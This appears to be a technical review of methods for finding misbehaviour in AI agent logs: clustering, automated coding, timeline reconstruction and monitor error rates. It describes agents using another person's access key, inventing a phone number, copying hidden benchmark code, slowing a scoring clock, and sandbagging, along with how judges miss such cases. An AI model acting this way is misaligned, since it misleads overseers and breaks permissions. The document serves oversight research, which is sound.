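The question in the summary prompt largely determines which categories can appear. Take three short fictional runs in which a server refuses access:

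| Question in the summary prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs grouped together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Back up a database | Back up a database | Write a sales report | 1 and 2 |
| How did the agent react to the error? | Looked for the cause | Repeated the command | Repeated the command | 2 and 3 |
| Whose access key did it use in the end? | A colleague's | Its own | A colleague's | 1 and 3 |

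Only the last question brings the borrowed keys together, and an analyst who knew to ask it could have written a scanner instead.

Zhong and colleagues have a model summarise each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. They prompt the model to leave out file and library names, because otherwise actions cluster by project. Embedding these summaries worked better than embedding the raw text in all three tests. With raw text, the first confirmed misbehaviour in the suggested reading order dropped from about 3rd place to 31st in one test, and by a few places in the other two. But leaving out details can also hide the problem. "Used an access key to upload a file" is an accurate summary of the backup run, but it omits whose key it was.

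The number of clusters matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 summaries describe how agents reacted to a refused upload. In 500 the agent repeated the command, in 490 it looked for the cause, and in ten it used another person's key. With two clusters, those ten would join whichever large group they most resemble, perhaps the cases where the agent looked for the cause.

If the analyst allows a third cluster, k-means tries to place it where it most reduces the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. Splitting a cluster into parts with n₁ and n₂ points reduces that total by

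n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (distance between the centres of the two parts)².

Let e be the distance between immediate and delayed retries, and d the distance between the borrowed keys and the investigations. Splitting the retries reduces the sum of squared distances to cluster centers by 250 × 250 / 500 × e², or 125e². Separating the borrowed keys from the investigations reduces it by 490 × 10 / 500 × d², or 9.8d². The borrowed keys get their own cluster only if d is more than about 3.6 times e. Otherwise the analyst gets two clusters of retries, and the borrowed keys stay in the same cluster as the investigations.

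The cluster's title is unlikely to mention the borrowed keys. If a model reads 20 of the cluster's 500 summaries, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them mentions one. Even if one does, the title will describe what most of the summaries have in common. Using more clusters would help, but Clio discards very small clusters to protect users' privacy. An analyst who adapts it to agent logs should remove that filter, since small clusters may be the most interesting ones.

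Some clustering algorithms look for dense regions and don't need the number of clusters to be fixed in advance. HDBSCAN, a common one, still needs a minimum cluster size. *Divergent Paths* (2026) sets it to five steps and puts all unassigned steps into a single "outlier" state. A behaviour that occurs four times can't form its own cluster, and would probably end up with unrelated steps in the outlier state. Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to look for unusual actions in three collections and found that the best minimum size was 2 in one, 128 in another and 256 in the third. They could find these values only because they already knew which actions were misbehaviour.

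Hodoscope is a tool that compares groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same benchmark. It places summaries of the agents' actions on a two-dimensional map, estimates how densely each group fills each region, and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A person then reads actions from regions where one group is unusually dense. On Commit0, where agents rewrite code removed from software libraries, reviewers using it found that agents could copy the original code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

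In each of the three tests, a reader following Hodoscope's order would reach a confirmed case within about four actions, compared with 6, 29 or 91 in random order, depending on the test. But the method needs a comparison group in which the behaviour is less common, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour seen in only one run may not form a visible cluster.

### Having a model read the findings

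The analyst can also skip the embeddings and ask a model to group the items directly. For the final model call in a Docent analysis plan, Transluce suggests an instruction such as "cluster these file-access failures by root cause". This lets the analyst say in words what the groups should be based on, which a distance between embeddings doesn't allow. But a model may overlook items in a long list, and its estimate of how many belong in each group is unreliable. It is better to count by having a model reread each log and choose from the proposed group names or "other".

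If there are too many findings for one model call, the analyst has to split them into batches. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into test environments for agents, shuffles summaries of runs into batches that mix different programs. A model looks for recurring patterns in each batch, and the team then measures how common each pattern is. Obstacles such as failed logins took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in successful ones.

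Rare behaviour can also be missed when a model looks for recurring patterns in batches of summaries. If a behaviour occurs in 2% of runs and each batch holds 50 summaries, only about a quarter of batches will contain it twice or more. In the rest it appears at most once, so the model is unlikely to report it.

The choice of model also affects the categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a study of agents that write research reports, had five language-model coders work independently and then combined their codes. It notes that both single coders and groups produce redundant or odd codes. Combining the lists reduces dependence on one coder, but someone still has to decide whether each unusual code is a mistake or a discovery.

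### AutoTraceGT: automating grounded theory

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) presents AutoTraceGT, which automates the stages of grounded theory. A language model performs each stage under separate instructions.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Open coding | Up to 50 messages from one log, with a memo on the preceding part | Codes of two to five words, each with step numbers, a quotation and a note; a new memo |
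| Axial coding | Codes from a batch of 30 logs | Categories with definitions and members; relations between them; a list of codes that fit nowhere |
| Codebook management | New categories and the existing codebook | A decision to add, merge, split or flag each category, with a reason |
| Theoretical coding | The finished codebook and its revision history | A core category and an explanation of why runs fail |

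The open coder is instructed to name a kind of behaviour rather than just describe an action. For example, it should use "persists without adjusting strategy" rather than "retries failed action". Such codes are easier to compare across tasks but involve more interpretation.

The process repeats with new batches until additions make up less than 20% of the codebook manager's actions in two consecutive rounds. With GPT-5-mini, building one codebook took three to six batches and cost $0.74 to $1.91.

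The revision history shows how a category grew. On logs from SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, the category "edit application errors" began with nine examples. The manager extended its definition twice and merged ten later proposals into it, including edits to the wrong file, duplicate insertions and speculative edits. By the tenth version it had 84 examples. Anyone measuring how often agents edit the wrong file would have to split the category again.

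Lu and colleagues say they tested AutoTraceGT on more than 7,500 runs, although their table of datasets adds up to 6,180. Most of these runs were short. The τ-bench codebook took 91 open-coding calls for three batches, or about 90 logs, so almost every log fitted into one chunk. SWE-agent took about 1.5 calls per log. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well the memo works. A log of 5,000 messages would need 100 chunks, and a rule about access keys from the first chunk would have to stay in a memo of three or four sentences through 99 rewrites.

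### Comparison with human codebooks

Human experts had already classified failures on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (simulated online shopping). AutoTraceGT used GPT-5-mini to build its own codebooks from the same runs, and GPT-5 judged which of their categories matched the experts' categories.

| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
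|---|---|---|---|
| Human categories | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| AutoTraceGT categories | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| Recall of human categories | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Runs whose human explanation the codebook covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |

The codebooks recovered most of what the experts had found. The exact recall figures are less certain because some don't fit the category counts. For example, 75.0% of 15 categories would be 11.25. The figures may be averages over several runs, or the counts may be wrong. The GAIA result for individual runs is also imprecise, since with 50 runs, 58.0% has a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 71%.

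Repeated rounds seem to improve recall. When GPT-5-mini produced a codebook in one pass, from as many logs as fitted into its context window, recall was 60.0% on ALFWorld, 54.5% on GAIA and 63.6% on WebShop. Part of this gap may be due to codebook size, because the one-pass codebooks had only 10 to 12 categories and a longer list has more chances to match.

To check the judge, two graduate students labelled 100 pairs of human and machine categories without seeing its answers. Their kappa was 0.74 with each other, and 0.66 and 0.76 with the judge. When they disagreed with the judge, the students had usually labelled a pair as a match and the judge had not, so the recall figures may be too low rather than too high. Nobody did a similar check of the judge's decisions on whether a codebook covered the explanation of an individual run.

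Low precision doesn't necessarily mean the extra categories are wrong, since the experts may have missed something. The same two students reviewed all 17 machine categories that had no human match and considered every one valid, although they agreed on only 14 as failures. One useful addition covers agents on GAIA that announce a new plan and then carry on as before. However, the students worked from AutoTraceGT's own definitions and notes, so they may have been more easily persuaded than readers who started from the logs.

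Where no human codebook exists for comparison, an analyst can evaluate a generated codebook with other measures. *LOGOS* (2025), another system modelled on grounded theory, calculates the share of codes that coders use, how much the codes overlap in meaning, and whether their frequencies stay similar on new data. A language model also scores how well the codes cover each text. These measures can expose a bloated or unstable codebook, but a vague code such as "handles a problem" would still score well on use and stability.

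### Do the codebooks really saturate?

Lu and colleagues interpret the falling share of new categories as a sign of saturation. But AutoTraceGT's codebook manager is instructed to merge a new category into an existing one whenever it finds a compatible match, so the share could fall even if new behaviour kept appearing.

The team tested this on SWE-agent by changing the instructions so that adding and merging needed equal justification. The average share of additions rose only from 12.5% to 12.9%, and the run still met the stopping rule, so the preference for merging can't be the main reason additions are rare. But it may affect the size of the codebook, which had 26 categories instead of 20. Some of that difference could be chance, since there was only one such run.

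The share of additions is an imperfect measure of new information. If the manager adds one category and makes nine merges, additions are 10% of its actions. If it also confirms ten relations between categories, which the published charts appear to count as actions, the share falls to 5%, even though the logs contained the same amount of new information.

The 20% threshold is also hard to compare with the usual 5% threshold in Guest and colleagues' formula, which divides the number of new codes by the number in the initial batch. If the first round gives 12 categories and a later round adds one, the result is 8%, which is above the 5% limit, but the same round could easily meet AutoTraceGT's threshold. In practice, nine of twelve SWE-agent runs ended with additions below 10%. But with a 10% threshold, GPT-4.1-mini had to process an average of seven more batches, about 210 logs, before stopping.

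The stopping rule can't have worked as described for GAIA and WebShop. Lu and colleagues list only 50 runs for each, enough for one batch of 30 and one of 20. The codebook starts empty, so every category in the first round is new, and the rule can't stop the process until after the third round. Unless these tests used smaller batches, the process ended because the logs ran out.

Saturation also depends on how detailed the codes are. In an early test, De Paoli and Mathis (2024), in *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric*, had GPT-3.5 produce up to about 15 codes for each of 39 interviews and remove duplicates after each one. This left 66 distinct codes out of 534, but the number of distinct codes kept growing at a roughly constant rate. They suggest treating the low share of distinct codes as a form of saturation. The low share is useful evidence that many codes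 repeat, but saturation usually means that new codes have become rare, which did not happen here.

Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *Big Meaning*, found a similar pattern when people coded news articles about refugees in Malaysia. Detailed codes kept accumulating, while the number of broad themes levelled off. They also tested a popular rule under which a researcher can stop after at least 13 documents if the last three added nothing new. For common codes, the rule was met with 9 codes found in a random sample of articles and 22 in a sample chosen for variety. When they instead counted each code only once it had become common, as a researcher deciding whether to stop would have to, new codes appeared after every apparent plateau.

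AutoTraceGT's rule counts broad categories, so it could be satisfied while the underlying codes are still changing. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't fully capture saturation, and suggest also considering how many examples each category has and whether the relations between categories are stable. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) likewise distinguishes several kinds of saturation, including running out of new codes and having fully developed categories.

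After the process has stopped, the analyst could test this more directly by adding logs that contain a behaviour known to be absent from the earlier batches. If the manager then merged "uses another person's key" into "finds a workaround", the analyst would know that the codebook looked complete because its categories were broad.

### Stability and shared blind spots

Lu and colleagues also ran AutoTraceGT three times for each of 12 combinations of dataset and model, using different logs each time. They compared the resulting codebooks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Codebooks from the same combination had an average similarity of 0.92, while the median for codebooks from different combinations was 0.79. This is good evidence that the codebooks' general content is repeatable.

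The similarity score between codebooks is weak evidence about individual categories. It seems to compare the average embedding of each codebook, so a rare category could appear in one run and be missing from the next with almost no effect on the score. The SWE-agent codebooks with 20 and 26 categories had a similarity of 0.96.

All four models in these tests came from OpenAI. The team also tried Google's Gemini-3-Flash on SWE-agent, where it typically produced 11 categories, so the level of detail depends partly on the model. Lu and colleagues caution that leading models may share blind spots and recommend treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review. They also note that they tested only single agents on public, English-language benchmarks.

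### Predicting failure from the categories

A category that describes important behaviour should help predict whether a run will fail. Lu and colleagues built codebooks from one set of runs, had a model label the first half of each run, and trained a classifier on the labels. The table gives the AUC with GPT-5-mini on other runs. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Go-Browse is a collection of web-browsing runs.

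| Basis for the prediction | τ-bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction by the model, with a few examples | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.702 |
| Codebook from a single prompt with examples | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| AutoTraceGT codebook | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Both codebooks together | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.772 |
| Ten clusters of embedded logs | 0.687 | 0.620 | 0.767 |

Across four models and three datasets, AutoTraceGT's codebook alone had a higher AUC than both direct prediction and the single-prompt codebook in only 5 of 12 cases. The two codebooks combined had a higher AUC than both in 10 cases, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. On τ-bench, ten simple clusters of whole logs predicted failure better than AutoTraceGT's categories did, but a reader learns much less from them about what went wrong.

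## Reconstructing one very long run

Some questions are about a single run, such as how an agent reached the result it submitted after six days of work, or whether it made anything up to get there. In the trial reported in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent made up a phone number while building and publishing an iPhone app. The evaluators discovered this only when they reviewed the log later.

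Sub-agents make such a review harder because the evidence may be spread across several logs. Suppose a user tells the main agent to use only the project's own access key. The main agent delegates an upload to a sub-agent without repeating the rule. Another sub-agent has saved a colleague's key in a shared settings file, and the uploading sub-agent reads that file and uses the key. Each of the three logs looks ordinary on its own. To find the violation, an analyst has to know the order of events, what the main agent passed on, and which agent saved the key.

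### One timeline for all the agents

In October 2026, AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool for reconstructing such runs. It builds on Inspect Scout from Meridian Labs and puts everything that happened in a run on one axis. It numbers the models' outputs in the order of the combined record and gives each sub-agent its own lane. It places a message from a human operator at the first output whose input contained that message.

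The axis shows order but not duration. A nine-hour wait for an experiment can take up no more room than listing a folder, and agents that worked at the same time may appear one after the other. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) uses clock time instead. Its timelines cover 13 runs of 30 hours each. A language model labelled the activities, and grid lines mark hourly resets. Clock time makes delays easier to find, but numbered outputs are better for linking an event to the exact text that preceded it.

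Transect uses ordinary program code to extract some events, including compactions, operator messages, token counts and the launch of sub-agents. This requires no judgement from a model, but the results depend on what the software logged. If a log has no entry for a compaction, Transect can infer one from a sudden drop in context size and marks the event as inferred.

Language models supply the rest. A judge model divides the main agent's work into phases and labels each one from a fixed list. The analyst writes one list for a whole family of similar tasks so that runs can be compared. The judge can also answer "none of the above". By default it receives only the first few hundred characters of each message and of any readable reasoning, so it would miss an idea that first appears late in a long message. If its answer leaves some turns without a label, Transect carries over an earlier one.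 An unbroken band of labels can therefore include turns that the judge didn't assess. The stored tables show which turns it did assess.

Each sub-agent gets a single label, based on its instructions. A sub-agent that was told to survey the literature but spent its time fixing a broken program still counts as a literature sub-agent. An experimental setting bases the label on excerpts from the sub-agent's work as well as its instructions.

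Transect links every label to the turns behind it and keeps the judges' individual answers so that other people can check them without new model calls. It also has a model write a headline and a short summary for each phase. Readers may rely on these summaries most, but agreement between judges on a label doesn't show that the summary next to it is accurate.

### A research agent's run

The worked example comes from a series of evaluations by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper and six days to write a paper of their own, which the original authors then graded. For one question, the agent had to design an alarm for models that classify rows of a table. The alarm had to go off when changes in the data made a model less accurate, but not when the changes were harmless,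 and it had to work without the correct answers.

Pilditch and colleagues analysed one attempt at this question by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The main agent, or orchestrator, produced 580 outputs and launched sub-agents 79 times. It received 57 messages from a human operator and compacted its context eight times. The graded run on the same question was probably a different attempt, because it used Claude Opus 4.8 and its paper has 36 references, while the paper from this run has 46.

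The timeline begins with a long period of setup and debugging, during which the operator often had to help with permissions. The agent then did most of its early literature reading. In the middle of the run, it alternated between building a benchmark, evaluating models on it and trying to falsify its own claims. Towards the end, it concentrated on drafting and reviewing the manuscript, using sub-agents for writing, citations and reviews.

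A shared axis also makes it easy to check whether interruptions changed what the agent was doing. A new phase began within ten tool calls of 28 of the 57 operator messages and four of the eight compactions. The run had 129 phases, an average of one every 4.5 outputs. If the counts use these phases and phase changes were random, about 92% of the messages would have had one within the next ten outputs, compared with the observed 49%. Many messages came during setup, when the agent may have stayed with one activity for longer. Pilditch and colleagues caution that the counts are not effects, and compared with this baseline, they don't suggest that interruptions triggered new phases.

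### Where the tokens went

Pilditch and colleagues write that the run generated 13 million tokens, 89% of them in sub-agents, but they divide 14.5 million tokens among the activities. They call the larger total "new work" and calculate it for each turn as

new work = output + uncached input + min(cache writes, growth in context).

Cache writes are the parts of the input that the model's provider stores for reuse in later calls. The growth in context can't be less than zero. Suppose a sub-agent's context grows from 10,000 to 13,500 tokens because 500 tokens of its own last output and a 3,000-token file were added. The sub-agent then writes 200 tokens. If all the added text goes into the cache, new work is 3,500 + 200 = 3,700 tokens. If the stored text had expired, the provider would have to store all 13,500 tokens again, but the formula would still count only the growth of 3,500.

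This removes most of the repetition that inflates token counts for agent logs. Some remains because the formula counts the 500 tokens once when the agent writes them and again when they enter its context. If ten sub-agents read the same draft, the formula counts the draft ten times.

The 14.5 million tokens therefore include text the agents read as well as text they wrote, whereas "generated" suggests only text they wrote. But if the agents had written 13 million tokens, they would have read only about 1.5 million, which is implausible for work that involves so many files and drafts. The "almost 13 million" may instead be the sub-agents' share of the total, since 89% of 14.5 million is 12.9 million. Pilditch and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is safer not to treat the smaller figure as a count of generated text.

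| Activity | New-work tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million | 54% |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million | 20% |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million | 15% |
| Thinking of solutions | 22,000 | 0.15% |
| Everything else, including building the benchmark and running tests | 1.6 million | 11% |

The table is less informative about the sub-agents than it seems, because Transect assigns their tokens to whatever the orchestrator was doing when it launched them. If a reviewer asked for another experiment and the orchestrator delegated it during self-review, the experiment would count as self-review. Tokens are also a poor measure of research effort, since a short command can start an experiment that runs for a day.

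Grouping the tokens by type of sub-agent gives a more useful lead. Citation sub-agents used about 5 million tokens, a third of the total, yet 18 of the agent's 46 references had no match in three registries of scholarly works, compared with 4 of 69 in the human-written paper. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but someone can look up 18 references quickly, and the citation sub-agents' logs should show where each one came from.

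### Following work from one agent to another

To follow work between agents, Pilditch and colleagues wrote another scanner that looks for files that one session wrote and a different session later read. A session is any separately logged conversation or task, including sub-agents, scheduled tasks and the chat with the operator. The scanner found 922 such connections among 131 sessions, and 346 of these connections linked one sub-agent to another. Two thirds of the 922 involved files in the manuscript folder, and a single draft of the experiments section accounted for 102.

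Each connection in these counts appears to stand for one writer, one reader and one file, so a file with many writers and readers can produce many connections without as many separate handovers. For example, eleven sessions that all wrote to the same draft and later read it could produce up to 110 connections. The high count for the manuscript folder shows that many agents shared those files, but it doesn't measure how much work passed between them.

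Individual connections are more useful. In one case, a sub-agent had instructions to address five major and four minor criticisms of the paper's presentation, and the log records it opening the document that contained them. A reviewer can then check the sub-agent's edits to see which criticisms it addressed. This check is essential because an agent can open a file without using its contents.

Pilditch and colleagues also tried to label the purpose of each connection. Fixed rules labelled 150 and a judge labelled 214, but the other 558, or 61%, remained unclear. The scanner, which they describe as a prototype, also leaves out some shell commands and messages that agents sent each other directly. If the sub-agent in the borrowed-key example had opened the settings file with such a command, the scanner would not have connected the two logs.

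### Two hypotheses in 580 outputs

A judge gave every orchestrator output one of ten research labels, or "other" if none fitted. It labelled 56 outputs as reflecting and 27 as interpreting evidence, but only two as hypothesising, which the codebook defines as proposing a new mechanism, approach or explanation. It labelled none as choosing a statistical analysis.

The agent may really have produced few ideas. The 22,000 tokens for thinking of solutions support this, and they come from a separate set of labels written for this task. But the same judge applied both sets to the same outputs and could give each output only one label from each set, so the two results probably share many errors.

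An agent can also state several ideas in little text. At 0.75 words per token, 22,000 tokens are about 16,500 words, and an agent could list six approaches in a single output. The number of outputs indicates how long the agent spent on hypotheses, not how many it had. The paper's more careful claim, that there is little evidence of a *sustained* stage of hypothesis generation, fits the data better than the claim that the agent had few ideas.

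Kirgis and colleagues found plenty of early ideas in their own run. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, and the researchers who wrote the original papers thought the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable. The agents' creativity failed later, when they responded to negative reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Pilditch and colleagues quote a remark about this later stage as consistent with their result. The remark is evidence that agents lack new ideas late in a run, but not that they have few at the start.

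The rule of one label per output could also hide hypotheses. In a single output, the agent might suggest that harmful changes in the data disturb the model's attention, say that it will test this, and then write 80 lines of code. That output would contain a hypothesis, an experimental design and engineering, but a judge that has to choose one label could reasonably choose engineering because it takes up most of the text. Many outputs may be mixed in this way, since the orchestrator made 554 tool calls in 580 outputs.

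The labels in this case appear to have missed something. The orchestrator produced both of the "hypothesising" outputs while planning theoretical results for a detector it had already proposed. If the detector was new, proposing it was clearly hypothesising, but no output has that label for the proposal. Either the judge gave the proposal another label, or the orchestrator's recorded outputs don't contain it. It is also suspicious that no output was labelled as statistical planning, because the task required a falsification test registered in advance, which is hard to prepare without deciding how to analyse the results.

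Some logs contain only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so the agent may act on a proposal that never appears in the recorded outputs. The proposal may also have come from a sub-agent. Sub-agents account for 89% of the tokens, but the research labels cover only the orchestrator's outputs. In both "hypothesising" outputs, the orchestrator delegated the theoretical work to a sub-agent, so any ideas the sub-agent had are unlabelled.

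An analyst could test these explanations by marking, yes or no, whether each output, including those of the sub-agents, proposes a new approach or explanation. If the count for the orchestrator rose from two to forty, and people confirmed the new cases, the one-label rule would be largely responsible for the low count. If most of the new cases came from sub-agents, the orchestrator had delegated its thinking. If the count hardly changed and most outputs included readable reasoning, a real shortage of ideas would be the best explanation. Even then, the setup might have caused the shortage, because permissions and other technical problems took up much of the agent's time.

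### Five readings by the same model

Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each output five times, and the most common label was used. Unlike Transect's default phase judge, it received the full text of the output and the details of the tool calls, with up to three outputs before and after for context. The evidence for reliability is how often the repeated labels agreed. All five research labels matched for 474 of the 580 outputs (81.7%), and all five task-specific labels matched for 82.1%.

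These figures show that the labels are fairly stable when the same model repeats the task, but not that the model recognises hypotheses. A judge that always chose labels from the tool call would give the same labels every time and miss every hypothesis that came with code. The figures also cover all labels together, so two rare cases hardly affect them. They are not corrected for chance agreement.

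The labels for reflecting and interpreting evidence were less stable than others. A judge could easily confuse these with hypothesising, so the labels that matter for this result may be the least certain. Transect stores all five answers, so an analyst could start by reading the outputs that received one or two votes for "hypothesising" but were given another label.

The short context is also a problem, because the definition requires a *new* idea and three outputs on either side don't show whether the agent had already suggested it 200 outputs earlier. Repeating the question five times with the same context can't reveal this kind of error.

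The judge was also the same model as the agent. If Opus 4.7 tends to treat a new idea as a routine engineering step, it may do so both when doing the research and when labelling the log. Transect can use judges from several developers instead, which could expose such a habit. It can also replace label names with neutral codes to test whether the judge relies more on the word "hypothesising" than on its definition. The most direct test would be to compare the judge's labels with labels from people who had not seen them, but the case includes no such labels.

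Pilditch and colleagues accept most of this. They call the case descriptive, say that stability doesn't establish validity, and treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. In their view, conclusions about the agent's research ability would require several runs on several tasks, independent labels from experts and a statistical model. These caveats are a good answer to the charge that they claim too much in the analysis itself. But in the abstract they single out the lack of hypothesis generation, a step they call arguably necessary for good science, without mentioning that the labels might have missed it.

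They also suggest changes to the setup, such as requiring the agent to compare several ideas before it starts writing. Testing this would take repeated runs with and without the requirement, because agents can behave differently under the same conditions. The 13 agents in *Is this machine playing?* had identical starting conditions but took up different activities at different times. With only one run of the research agent, we can't tell whether Opus 4.7 typically produces two "hypothesising" outputs on this task or whether this run was unusual.

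## Estimating what automated review misses

When a judge finds very few cases, such as two "hypothesising" outputs among 580, the behaviour may be rare or the judge may have missed most of it. To find out which, an analyst needs to know how often the judge misses real cases and how often it flags false ones. Estimating these error rates requires segments that people have labelled, including some that the judge did not flag.

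### Precision, recall and false alarms in one example

Suppose a collection has 10,000 log segments, and in 100 of them an agent uses an access key without permission. A judge catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

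Recall, the share of real cases that the judge caught, is 80/100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless segments that it flagged, is 198/9,900, or 2%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80/278, or 29%. Most of the flags are on harmless segments, despite the low false-positive rate, because these segments outnumber real cases by 99 to 1.

Precision therefore depends on *prevalence*, the share of all segments that show the behaviour:

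precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)).

The same judge would have a precision of 82% if one in ten segments showed the behaviour, and 4% if one in a thousand did. So precision measured on a test set with many cases, like the one behind the refusal scanner's near-perfect score, is a poor guide to precision on ordinary logs. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, but only if real cases in those logs are about as hard to recognise as those in the test set, and harmless segments about as easy to misread.

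### Correcting a rate

The judge flagged 2.78% of the segments, almost three times the true rate of 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come partly from real cases and partly from false alarms:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

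In the example this is (0.0278 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is exactly right because the calculation uses the judge's true error rates. In practice the analyst has to estimate those rates from a labelled sample, and small errors in the estimates can change the result a great deal.

| Assumed recall | Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 2% | 1.1% |
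| 90% | 2% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 3% | Below zero |

An error of half a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate changes the estimate by more than half, while an error of ten points in recall hardly changes it, because false alarms make up most of the flags and the formula subtracts them all. A negative estimate means that the assumed false-positive rate is too high for these logs or that chance produced unusually few flags.

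Suppose the analyst estimated the 2% false-positive rate from 500 harmless segments, of which the judge flagged ten. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%, so the corrected prevalence could be anything from zero to 2.3%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 points would take about 19,000 labelled harmless segments, more than the collection holds. The formula is much more useful for common behaviour. If 30% of the segments showed the behaviour, the same uncertainty would leave the corrected figure between about 29% and 31%.

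For rare behaviour, it takes less work to have people read all 278 flags. They would confirm 80, and the false-positive rate would no longer matter. The only remaining unknown would be how many cases are in the segments the judge did not flag.

When comparing agents whose runs differ in length, an analyst should estimate the error rates separately for each agent, or at least separately for short and long runs.

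### Reading what the judge did not flag

Suppose the analyst reads 300 of the 9,722 unflagged segments, chosen at random, and finds no missed cases. If the true rate of missed cases were *q*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *q*)^300, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. This is the basis of the "rule of three": if a random sample of *n* segments contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/*n*.

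One percent of 9,722 is 97, so the clean sample is compatible with 97 missed cases. The judge's recall would then be 80/177, or 45%. The example actually contains 20 misses, and a sample of 300 would include none of them slightly more than half the time. To lower the bound to 20 missed cases, the analyst would have to read about 1,460 segments and find no misses.

The bound also assumes that the reader recognises every case. If the reader catches only 80% of them, the bound rises to 1.25%, or about 120 missed cases. The segments should come from many runs, since turns from the same run aren't independent.

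*Stratified sampling* makes better use of the reader's time. The analyst divides the unflagged segments into groups, called strata, by how likely they are to contain misses. A segment might be suspicious because it matched a phrase search, a different model flagged it, or the judge scored it just below the threshold. The analyst then samples each group separately and scales each result up to the group's size.

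Suppose 722 of the unflagged segments look suspicious for one of these reasons and 9,000 do not. The analyst reads 150 from each group, and finds four cases among the suspicious segments and none among the others. The estimated number of misses is

4/150 × 722 + 0/150 × 9,000 = 19.

The 19 estimated misses and the 80 confirmed flags make 99 cases, for a recall of 81%. Pooling the two samples before scaling up would give 4/300 × 9,722, or about 130 misses, which is too high because the analyst deliberately oversampled suspicious segments.

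If 18 of the 20 misses are in the suspicious group, the standard error of this estimate is about 14 cases, compared with 25 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need about 950 segments to be as precise. But the upper bound is worse, because finding nothing in 150 ordinary-looking segments is still consistent with a rate of 2%, or 180 cases among the 9,000. If the judge and the warning signs all miss the same kind of case, those cases end up in the large group that the analyst has barely read. The analyst therefore has to read some segments from that group, and at least one warning sign should come from a source other than the judge.

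### Tests against human labels

Researchers have measured judges' error rates on several collections of labelled runs. In October 2025, METR released MALT, a set of 10,919 runs on software and research tasks, mainly to test judges that look for reward hacking (exploiting a task or its scoring in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability). Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 runs by hand and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with some behaviour of interest. In 1,505 of the latter, the behaviour resulted from METR's own prompts.

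Each judge read a run in chunks, with the first five messages repeated in every chunk, and gave it a score from 0 to 10. METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. If 1% of the runs in a collection contain reward hacking, only 15% of the runs flagged by a judge with these error rates would contain it.

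The 87% probably overstates recall on ordinary logs. METR found the natural cases through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so the test excludes any case that all three missed. The sample is also small. If it consisted of the 103 natural cases of reward hacking in MALT, the 95% interval for recall is about 79% to 92%. METR notes that its judges missed a few obvious cases that it found by other means. In one, an agent had slowed the clock that the scoring program used to time the agent's code. The judge, o4-mini, returned a score of 0 and a statement that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

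METR also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless have the wrong label. If all of these errors are overlooked behaviour, that is about 490 runs, compared with the 171 natural cases METR found and confirmed. This suggests that most of the natural cases in the collection may still be unlabelled. The judges' scores don't include these runs, because METR tested the judges only on reviewed runs.

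These judges are no longer current, and the choice of model makes a large difference. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which focused on cheaper models, measured miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Some models that rarely raised false alarms also missed many cases, so the benchmark reports the two error rates separately.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested a simpler judgement, whether an agent operating a phone had completed its task. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by four agents across 68 apps. Two to four students labelled each run and settled disagreements by discussion. The team combined six judging methods with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the most accurate combination used one of the simplest methods, a single prompt with the actions and 48 evenly spaced screenshots.

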